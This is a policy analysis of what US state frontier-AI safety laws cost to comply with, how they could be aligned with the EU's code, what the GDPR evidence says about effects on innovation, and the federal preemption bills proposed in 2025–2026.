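In August 2025, the California Assembly Appropriations Committee (2025) reported SB 53's expected costs to the state but gave no figure for companies. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The bill still included yearly audits at the time.

The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed $2.2 million and eight posts for the Department of Justice, and $618,000 and two posts for the Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The total is about $2.8 million a year to run the law.

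New York and Illinois require large developers to help pay for the regulator. If New York's office also cost $2.8 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $560,000. Matching the wording of two laws would not reduce this charge unless the states also shared staff or one relied on the other's checks.

### Estimates in hours

The nearest federal precedent is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed under President Biden's since-rescinded AI order. The rule would have required developers of advanced models to report every quarter on their training plans, security and safety test results (Federal Register, 2024). BIS estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies.

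Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the estimated 5,000 reporting hours among 15 companies to get 333 each, the lowest possible average. If only five companies had to report, the average would be 1,000 hours. Trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, told BIS that the 5,000-hour estimate was far too low.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, also asked three AI chatbots to estimate the first-year compliance work for one company. ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140. He concluded that official figures tend to be too low, but ChatGPT's estimate was below the official average and Grok's was only slightly above it.

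*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applies a similar method to New York's RAISE Act. The chatbots' estimates of compliance time ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart took the wide range as a sign that the law's cost was unpredictable, but it could equally mean that chatbots are bad at this task. Their estimates were also based on the bill before New York rewrote it, and they were published by a critic of the bill. Still, they are among the few estimates for a state law of this kind.

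Even the highest figure, 2,810 hours, is small for a large developer. At $1,000 an hour, a high rate for work that the company's own staff would mostly do, those hours would cost $2.8 million. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company just above New York's $500 million threshold, and 0.03% for Corley.

Official paperwork estimates are not much more reliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, which examined 200 federal estimates. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. Agencies often rely on an analyst's judgement and rarely check the figure once companies have started filing.

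### Why privacy-law figures look so much larger

Privacy laws have much larger total compliance costs because they cover many more companies. When California planned new privacy rules, the state's economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the risks of how it uses personal data. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768 per business. Across 13,082 to 52,326 businesses, they estimated a total of $89 million to $354 million, according to Rinehart.

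Ten frontier developers would have to spend $8.9 million each to reach even the lower total. Many of the businesses in the privacy estimate are also small, so they may need to hire outside consultants, whereas a frontier developer already employs lawyers and safety staff. The estimate covers only one state's rules, so it does not measure the extra cost to companies of differences between states' privacy laws.

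### The $600 billion figure

Trade groups have published far larger estimates. In November 2025, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* claimed that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

The figure has two parts:

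1. CCIA assumed that uniform rules would raise the use of AI among federal contractors by 20%. Since it had found that workers using AI are 15% more productive, it multiplied the two to get a 3% gain. It applied this to $1.3 trillion of contracts over ten years, which gives $39 billion.
2. CCIA took a forecast by Penn Wharton that AI will make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. It added up the extra output for each year and assumed that 17.3% of it would go to the federal government in tax, which gives $561 billion.

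The second part counts AI's entire forecast contribution to the economy as a benefit of preemption. That would be right only if, without action by Congress, AI added nothing to growth until 2035. CCIA argues only that state laws would slow adoption and delay most of the benefits. If state laws reduced the gain by 5%, also an invented number, the same method would give $28 billion instead of $561 billion.

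The result also depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions. CCIA put the total at up to $269 billion in another version of the calculation, less than half as much. Neither version measures compliance costs at any company, and both cover state AI laws of every kind, so they cannot show what three laws for frontier developers cost.

Supporters of SB 53 had no more data for their opposite view. In August 2025, Encode (2025) and the bill's other sponsors told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", but the bill still included the audits, which companies were not generally doing. Only frontier developers have the records that could settle the dispute, and none appears to have published what it spends on complying with any of the four laws.

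### What overlapping regulators cost other companies

The best research on overlapping rules concerns American federal agencies. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) studied what happens to companies when several agencies regulate the same subject. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, into 100 topics, then measured how widely each topic's text was spread among agencies. A topic scores 0 if one agency handles it alone and 0.5 if two agencies share it equally.

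They then used each company's annual reports to estimate how much each topic mattered to it, and combined the two measures into a score for the company. Their data had 60,573 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared companies within the same industry, and the same company over time, adjusting for the total amount of regulation.

Companies with more fragmented regulation had higher overheads, lower productivity and profits, and slower growth. In the working-paper version of their study, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) found that when a company's fragmentation score rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much scores vary), its overheads rose by 3.8% of a standard deviation. On the paper's figures, that is about $1 a year for every $100 of the company's assets.

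This result does not transfer directly to frontier AI. For a developer with $50 billion in assets, it would imply about $500 million a year in extra overheads, far more than filing documents with a few more regulators could plausibly cost. The study's score covers everything a company does that federal agencies regulate, while the AI laws discussed here concern one subject. The sample consists mostly of ordinary listed companies, and small companies were harmed most. The study did not cover states or foreign governments.

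Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared documents that agencies wrote jointly with documents they wrote alone. The harm was significantly weaker when agencies wrote together, which suggests that inconsistent rules cost companies more than duplicate ones. If the same is true of AI laws, shared definitions would probably help more than removing a second filing. New York has already adopted this kind of coordination by copying California's definitions.

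A later study, described in the CLS Blue Sky Blog post *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets*, found that fragmented federal oversight also deters company takeovers. It too suggests that how governments divide up regulation can matter more than the amount.

### A patchwork or a common standard

Business groups often call state AI laws a patchwork, in which each state adds different rules until companies can no longer offer one product nationwide. In January 2026, the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, warned Congress of "growing regulatory fragmentation". CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025.

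Those numbers have little bearing on frontier models. The list CCIA used was last updated in July 2025, before California or New York enacted its frontier law, so none of the three laws discussed here is among the 131. A company that sells AI tools for hiring or health care may well face a patchwork of state laws, but alignment with the EU's code would not help it, because the code does not cover those products.

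For frontier models, the patchwork argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. That October, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned of "a medley of compliance burdens". It compared SB 53 with New York's bill, which the legislature had passed but Governor Hochul had not yet signed. Most of the differences it found have since disappeared or shrunk.

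| Difference CCIA found in 2025 | After New York's amendments |
|---|---|
| New York required safeguards against unreasonable risk before release | Removed |
| Severe harm began at 100 deaths or serious injuries in New York, and above 50 in California | Both above 50 |
| Maximum penalties of $10 million, then $30 million, in New York; $1 million in California | $1 million, then $3 million, in New York; $1 million in California |
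| Incident reports within 72 hours in New York; 15 days in California | Unchanged |
| Only California planned a public computing cluster | Unchanged, but it gives developers no duties |

Lawyers now describe the laws very differently from how the trade groups do. Davis Wright Tremaine called the three state laws "substantially harmonized" after Illinois acted. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The new frontier* that the amendments brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) found that the two laws have the same scope, apart from small additions in New York, such as an exemption for universities' academic research. Law firms earn money by advising clients on differences between laws, so they have no obvious reason to understate those differences.

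Davis Wright Tremaine still advised developers to plan separately for each state's agency, audit rules and whistleblower protections. Illinois's audit requirement is probably the most expensive of these differences. It does not duplicate a duty elsewhere, so a company would avoid the cost of the audit only if Illinois dropped it or accepted another check in its place.

The patchwork argument is more convincing as a forecast. California's AB 1 and the proposed audit bill in New York could make the states' laws diverge again, and other states may write laws of their own. A company cannot be sure that the documents it prepares for 2028 will still satisfy three states in 2030. Matching laws would reduce this uncertainty only if the states also coordinate their later changes.

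The overlap between state and EU rules is smaller, and there is less evidence about it. The law firm Freshfields wrote in *Compliance in a Global AI Market* that companies already complying with the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be "well-positioned" to meet SB 53's transparency and reporting duties. That suggests a fairly high value of s, but Freshfields did not estimate one. Its comparison is also partly wrong, because it found that California and the EU have similar deadlines for reporting incidents by looking at the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The code's deadlines for general-purpose models can be as short as two days.

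### A rough limit on the saving

The saving has not been measured, so the best available guide is a calculation from weak numbers. Suppose that each of the four regimes, on its own, would require 2,810 hours of work from Corley in the first year, the highest of the chatbots' estimates for New York. If no work carried over from the EU to the states, the three state laws would add 8,430 hours. On these assumptions, at $1,000 an hour, perfect alignment could save at most $8.4 million, or 0.08% of Corley's revenue.

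If 80% of the work already carries over, the state laws add only 1,686 hours, worth about $1.7 million. Perfect alignment would save all of that, but the narrower recognition that keeps the states' duties on publication, internal use and whistleblowers would save only part. The true hours could be several times higher without changing the conclusion for a company of Corley's size, though the saving would matter more to a company just above the revenue threshold.

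The financial savings may understate the benefit of alignment. A developer can easily pay for 1,686 hours of work, but some of those hours would come from the few people who understand both its models and the law. In the first days after a serious incident, these people may be trying to contain the model while also writing to four regulators. A shared incident form could therefore be worth having even if it saved only a few thousand dollars a year.

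Companies could replace these guesses with little effort. From January 2027, when New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect, they could record the hours they spend on safety work, on their main documents and on each regulator's version. Illinois's framework and audit duties start a year later, so the first full count would cover 2028. A state considering whether to recognise the code could ask for those records before deciding. If a developer says duplicate rules are a heavy burden but won't show how many hours they take, legislators have good reason to doubt the claim.

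## Innovation and competition

Harmonisation would save large developers too little paperwork to change how fast they build models. Changing the rules themselves could have a larger effect. If California copied the stricter duties in the EU's code, companies that don't already follow them might release models later. If it also dropped its revenue test, young companies would face new costs. There is little evidence so far that the code or SB 53 has slowed any developer, but both are new, and most research on European rules concerns a very different law.

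### How alignment could speed or slow development

| Mechanism | What it means | Likely effect | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings freed for research | A company spends less on duplicate documents and more on building models | Slightly faster | Research budgets grow after two laws are aligned, compared with those of companies outside both laws |
| Legal certainty | Companies and investors know which rules will apply, so they postpone fewer decisions | Faster | Investment rises once the rules are clear, even if compliance costs stay the same |
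| Release in several markets at once | One set of documents is enough to launch everywhere | Faster where customers used to wait | Earlier launches in the slower market, and no later ones elsewhere |
| Stricter duties in new places | A state copies a European duty that it lacked | Slower for companies that don't already meet it | More time between finishing a model and releasing it |
| Fixed costs | Compliance costs each company about the same, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue | Slower for small companies | Fewer new developers after a law takes effect |

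The savings are the easiest to estimate. Corley would save at most about $8.4 million in the first year, while The Future Society put the investment in a single model of that scale at about €2 billion.

Safety work can be far more expensive than preparing documents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also paused some work on an upcoming model, Astra, until it could add stronger security. No law required OpenAI to do this, but a law requiring similar safeguards would presumably delay companies that lack them.

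Release dates are harder to interpret, because the gap between two markets can close without anyone getting a model sooner. Suppose Corley finishes a model on 1 March 2027 and launches it in the United States that day, but waits until 29 March in Europe to give outside evaluators the twenty working days that the code recommends. If California made this wait mandatory, Corley would launch in both markets on 29 March, and the gap would close only because Americans waited four weeks longer.

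### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on how European rules affect technology companies comes from the GDPR, which has limited the use of personal data since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached at least 10,000 installations fell nearly as much, so users would have wanted some of the missing apps.

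In Janßen and colleagues' model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. The GDPR raised the cost and, by restricting targeted advertising, lowered the revenue. For example, an app expected to earn $12,000 and cost $10,000 is worth launching, but not if the cost rises to $11,000 and the revenue falls to $10,500. In the team's survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

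The fall in the number of apps may overstate the GDPR's effect. The law applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding unaffected apps to compare. The fall would also include the effects of anything else that changed in the app store at the same time.

Studies of investment have better comparison groups. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. In Europe's data-dependent industries, financing rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. An earlier version of the paper (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a likely reason. Courts had not yet tested many of the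 law's requirements, so investors could not tell which products complied, and distant investors found this harder to judge than local ones did.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, an earlier study of venture investment, found much smaller effects after the EU passed the law in 2016 than after it took effect in 2018. If the rules for frontier models follow the same pattern, data from before August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, will understate their effect.

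The GDPR also helped the largest suppliers of website services, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which outside companies each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

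Both overall figures were back to their earlier levels by the end of the year, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. The disruption may have been temporary, or some websites may have learned that they could ignore the law, since regulators issued few fines in 2018.

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used 4.7 million European patent applications to study the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's climate programme. They found no absolute fall in European patenting after any of the three, and the EU did better than the United States in AI. They attributed only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and US to regulation.

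This is useful evidence against the idea that regulation explains most of Europe's technology gap. It is weaker evidence that the AI Act did no harm, because a field can keep growing but more slowly than it would have without the Act. Tomić and Dragičević also point out that the EU paired the Act with large subsidies, including €43 billion for the chip industry. A patent count does not capture apps that were never launched or models that companies kept out of Europe, so their results and those of Janßen and colleagues can both be true.

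### How far the comparison goes

Almost every business that handles Europeans' data must obey the GDPR, while the state laws and the EU's stricter tier cover only a few developers. An app that earns a few thousand dollars a year may not be worth the cost of compliance, but a company that has invested €2 billion in a model will not abandon it over €1.4 million of evaluations and documents. A wave of exits like the one in Google's app store after the GDPR is therefore very unlikely among frontier developers.

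The GDPR also limits the use of personal data, which many companies need to earn money. The frontier laws mostly require companies to test, document and report, although the code's rule on acceptable risk could stop a release.

The finding on uncertainty applies better here. Nobody yet knows how the AI Office will judge whether a company's criteria for acceptable risk are strict enough, just as nobody knew in 2018 how courts would interpret parts of the GDPR. If California copied the code's wording now, it would take on the same uncertainty, and its courts could interpret that wording differently from the AI Office.

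The GDPR was meant to harmonise the privacy laws of the EU's member countries, but Johnson and colleagues note that important differences between national regulators persisted.

### Models that reached Europe late

The most direct evidence on frontier models comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

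GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, a total that seems to count the EU and the UK separately. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. GovAI identified causes from public sources, so the results depend partly on what companies chose to say.

*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the AI Act among the reasons companies most often give for late launches. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. Its data include ten months in which the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied, but end before the Commission could enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

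The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, because the UK adopted the GDPR before it left the EU, yet companies delayed more models in the EU. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If that is right, identical laws do not ensure that two jurisdictions get a model at the same time, because their regulators also have to interpret those laws in the same way.

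Other delays affected finished products. The first four in the table come from TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, and the last two come from Mayo's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) and AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026).

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | Regulation in general |
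| Google's AI Overviews | Arrived nine months late, at first in only eight countries | Regulation in general |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Left out of the 2025 launch | Regulation in general |
| Apple Intelligence | Arrived late, with the iOS 18.4 update | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones | Withheld in June 2026 and still missing in October | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's HomeView device | No release | Regulatory disputes |

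The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple (2025) said that, according to the Commission, it could not legally offer some earlier features to its own users until it had made them available on other companies' products. Apple and the Commission also blame each other for the missing Siri features (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). CEPA, a think tank, found that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying launches to make a political point.

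Whoever is right, none of the specific reasons in the table concerns catastrophic risk, so aligning SB 53 with the code would not have brought any of these products to Europe sooner.

### What is known since the code and SB 53 took effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with the help of more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, said it was too early to assess in detail how the code, SB 53 and similar laws were affecting companies' behaviour or the results of that behaviour. SB 53 had then been in force for about a month.

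GovAI's data, which run three months further, show that delays generally became rarer over the years. For the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. Some models were available only to selected organisations, mainly because of abilities such as hacking.

In June 2026, a US export control order barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to CSIS, and Anthropic withdrew Fable, which had been widely available. GovAI concluded that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

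Investment figures are much weaker evidence of a state law's effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion in 2025, but SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. Investors were also responding to rapid progress in AI, which would hide any small effect of a state law.

A survey by the trade group The App Association found that nearly 60% of small European technology companies had experienced product delays because of regulation, compared with 44% of small American ones (reported in Jones, 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). This is limited evidence about the effects of frontier-AI rules, because the question covered regulation generally and few if any of these companies train frontier models.

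### Whether safety rules protect the largest companies

Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stronger rules OpenAI now wants in California could become a "moat" against newer competitors. A newcomer would have to pay for the safety staff and monitoring tools that established companies already have, before it had much income. Kimura added that the rules might be needed anyway. OpenAI made a similar point about cost in its 2025 letter to Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

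The state laws exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. More importantly, any newcomer that can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations has already raised far more than the $2.8 million that a year of compliance might cost, by the highest of the chatbots' estimates for New York.

The strength of this reply depends on which EU rules a state copies. If California dropped its revenue test to match the EU, or replaced it as AB 1 would, Birchall would probably have to meet the full duties. The same $2.8 million would be 1.4% of Birchall's $200 million revenue, compared with 0.03% for Corley. A state worried about the effect on newcomers could copy the code's incident form or evaluator rules and keep its own revenue threshold.

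Customers may also favour large developers, even if the law exempts small ones. Johnson and colleagues suggest that businesses prefer big suppliers partly because those suppliers seem more likely to comply with the rules, which reduces the customer's legal risk. A bank choosing a model might likewise prefer a developer with a published safety framework. Birchall could publish one voluntarily, but it would then incur much of the cost the exemption was meant to spare it.

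Some evidence suggests that investors value experience with European rules. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examined company valuations around April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. Companies that had a larger presence in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns. The paper attributes this to their existing knowledge of how to deal with EU regulators. If California copied the code, companies that already follow it would have a similar advantage over a developer that sells only in America. But the 2021 proposal did not yet contain the rules for general-purpose models, and the effect was stronger for high-risk uses of AI, so the size of any advantage for frontier developers is unknown.

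Publication duties may increase competition rather than reduce it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can have this effect. A new company can read its rivals' safety frameworks and copy their methods, which it could not do if the rivals sent those frameworks only to the AI Office.

### What states can learn from different rules

Full alignment would also make it harder to find out which rules work. Nobody knows yet whether Illinois's yearly audits will make companies safer, and Illinois could not have adopted them if it had insisted on matching the other laws exactly. Other states are considering different rules. According to CSIS, a Michigan bill would require outside checks, while a Massachusetts bill would only require companies to disclose whether they use them.

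CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and argues that Congress should learn from their experiments. Its main finding so far is that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones became law. That shows what legislatures will pass, but not what reduces risk. No developer has had to follow SB 1047's shutdown rule, so nobody knows how it would have worked.

It is also hard to test frontier-AI laws by comparing states, because the same few companies operate in all of them. When one state raises its minimum wage, economists can compare its shops with those across the border. But if an Illinois auditor finds that Corley skipped a safety test, Corley will presumably fix the problem for every customer. Californians would benefit as much as people in Illinois, so a comparison of the two states would show no difference even if the audits worked.

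Illinois could learn more by counting the breaches that companies miss and auditors find, and checking whether the number falls over time. Incident deadlines are easier to compare, because a developer may report the same incident to New York up to 12 days before it reports it to California, which has a longer deadline. California should adopt New York's deadline if the early reports let officials warn other companies in time, but the shorter deadline achieves little if those reports usually turn out to be wrong or nearly empty.

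Another argument for keeping rules different is that a shared rule can lock in an early mistake. Bommasani and colleagues cite the history of the internet to warn that early policy choices can have lasting effects that are hard to reverse. The states' shared definition of a critical safety incident is an example. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed its weakness, and three legislatures will now have to amend their laws to correct it everywhere.

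The EU may have a similar problem. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the EU's AI rules a "rigidity trap" because they took years to negotiate and are hard to adapt to new technology. The EU did amend the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, but mainly by postponing duties.

This argument has limits, because a state that writes its own law can also make mistakes and be just as slow to correct them. States with matching laws can also copy good corrections from one another, as New York copied California's text in about three months.

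### Shared duties with room for trials

States can adopt the same basic duties and still experiment with others. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. States could agree on common wording for these measures and on a common incident form, and each could still add to them. Illinois's audit would fit this arrangement because a company can undergo it without rewriting the documents it uses elsewhere.

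The incident definition shows why states should be free to add to the shared text as well as to create separate duties. California could require companies to use the same form to report intrusions that injure nobody, without waiting for New York and Illinois to agree. Companies would have to watch for one more kind of event, but they wouldn't have to design a new document.

A trial should also have an end date. For example, Illinois could let its audit duty expire in 2033 unless the legislature renewed it after reading a public review of the results. By then, the review could draw on several rounds of audits.

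Some state policy trials would affect people far outside the state that runs them. If one state required its own approval before release, a company that launches nationwide on a single day might hold the model back everywhere. An audit of past conduct does not delay a launch. States that want to experiment should therefore start with extra checks and reports, and require much stronger evidence before adopting a measure that can stop a release.

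## Federal preemption

A state can align its law with the EU's only if Congress leaves it free to have such a law. Since 2025, members of Congress have proposed several times that federal law displace state AI laws, which is called preemption. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026. The earliest would have removed state rules without replacing them. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state rules with federal duties that are in several ways closer to the EU's code than the state laws are.

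### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so a state law that conflicts with it has no effect. Congress can displace state law expressly. The federal meat inspection law, for example, forbids states from imposing requirements on slaughterhouses "in addition to, or different than" its own. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on those words to strike down California's rules on how slaughterhouses handle pigs that cannot walk.

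Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left the states no room for their own rules. This is called field preemption. For example, only the federal government sets radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants. A state may reject a new plant because it would cost too much, but it may not regulate reactor safety.

Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs Congress's goals. Suppose a federal law required developers to keep reports of stolen models secret, and a state required them to publish the reports. The federal law would override the state's rule even if Congress had written nothing about state law. The Massachusetts law on trade with Burma was preempted because it interfered with federal sanctions.

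A federal rule can be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour is a floor, and many states require more. The federal meat inspection law is a ceiling, so states cannot add to its requirements. If Congress enacted a ceiling with stricter duties than any state has now, Americans would have more protection than they do today, at least until the federal rules fell behind the technology.

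### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the federal government. It needs a basis in the Constitution or in an act of Congress, and neither gives the President a general power to cancel state statutes. A federal agency's regulation can displace state law only if Congress authorised the agency to make it.

The President can put pressure on a state by ordering the Justice Department to sue, or by ordering agencies to withhold grants where Congress has given them that choice. But a judge decides whether the state law is valid, and the government has to show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, not just with the President's policy.

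### From the moratorium to the White House recommendations

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year pause on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The pause would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It included no safety duties to replace those laws. Negotiators cut the period to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause. If it had passed, California probably could not have enforced SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed two months later.

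The Trump administration then looked for ways to act without a new statute. CSIS reports that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when deciding who gets AI funding. The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission to check whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work. In November, Republican lawmakers tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

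Trump's December 2025 order set up a litigation task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". With no federal AI statute to rely on, the task force would have to use the constitutional limits that apply when Congress has not legislated, such as the rule against excessive burdens on interstate trade. No court appears to have ruled on any of the three frontier laws, and SB 53 was still in effect a year after the order.

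In March 2026 the White House sent Congress short recommendations for a national AI law. According to CSIS, the White House called for a light-touch framework that would override existing and future state AI laws.

The administration became more worried about frontier models in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software flaws on its own. Officials briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but the order Trump signed in June set up only voluntary testing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House remained sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

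### The bills of 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would build on the state laws, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Two days later, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The table compares these bills with the 2025 moratorium and with the Senate bill under negotiation in September.

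| Proposal | What it would override | What would replace it | Who would enforce it | When the override ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state laws that restrict AI | Nothing | Nobody, as it created no duties | After ten years, later cut to five |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | State laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, licensed outside verifiers, whistleblower protection | Federal and state attorneys general | Three years after enactment |
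| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Frameworks, model reports, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours, licensed assessors for the largest developers | The federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in | No end date |
| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | A duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophe, and a government power to block unsafe models | The federal government, with a right to challenge a block in court | Not public |

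Reuters got the details of the Senate bill from interviews with unnamed aides and other people close to the talks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, names the negotiators as Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published the bill's text, and their main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would override some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording because it was "not precise enough". Safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

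Two proposals of 19 November would instead keep stricter state laws: Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER provisions and an outline for the SAFE AI Act. Trahan's revision matters more because it changes the leading bill's requirements from a maximum for state laws to a minimum, at least in the version that its main Democratic sponsor now supports.

### How the June draft became narrower

The Great American AI Act would have overridden any state law that specifically regulates how companies develop AI models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", and listed only two other California laws as preempted. The bill itself did not distinguish between federalized and preempted laws, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out.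 DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

One of the other two was California's law on training data, so the draft would have removed a state rule that resembles one of the EU's.

The draft's line between developing a model and deploying it would also have been hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of chatbot laws. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive preemption, but one that makes a company train its model differently might not.

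Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft takes the current floor "and turns it into a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

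The sponsors narrowed the override in July. Bullock then called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in endorsements that Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office published as *What They're Saying*. Her office says the consumer group Public Knowledge also came to support the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and the lack of any whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

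### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

Under section 9 of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*), no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Several state powers would survive:

- laws that apply to everyone and do not target AI developers;
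- rules on how other businesses and people use AI;
- laws protecting children from harm by AI systems;
- rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

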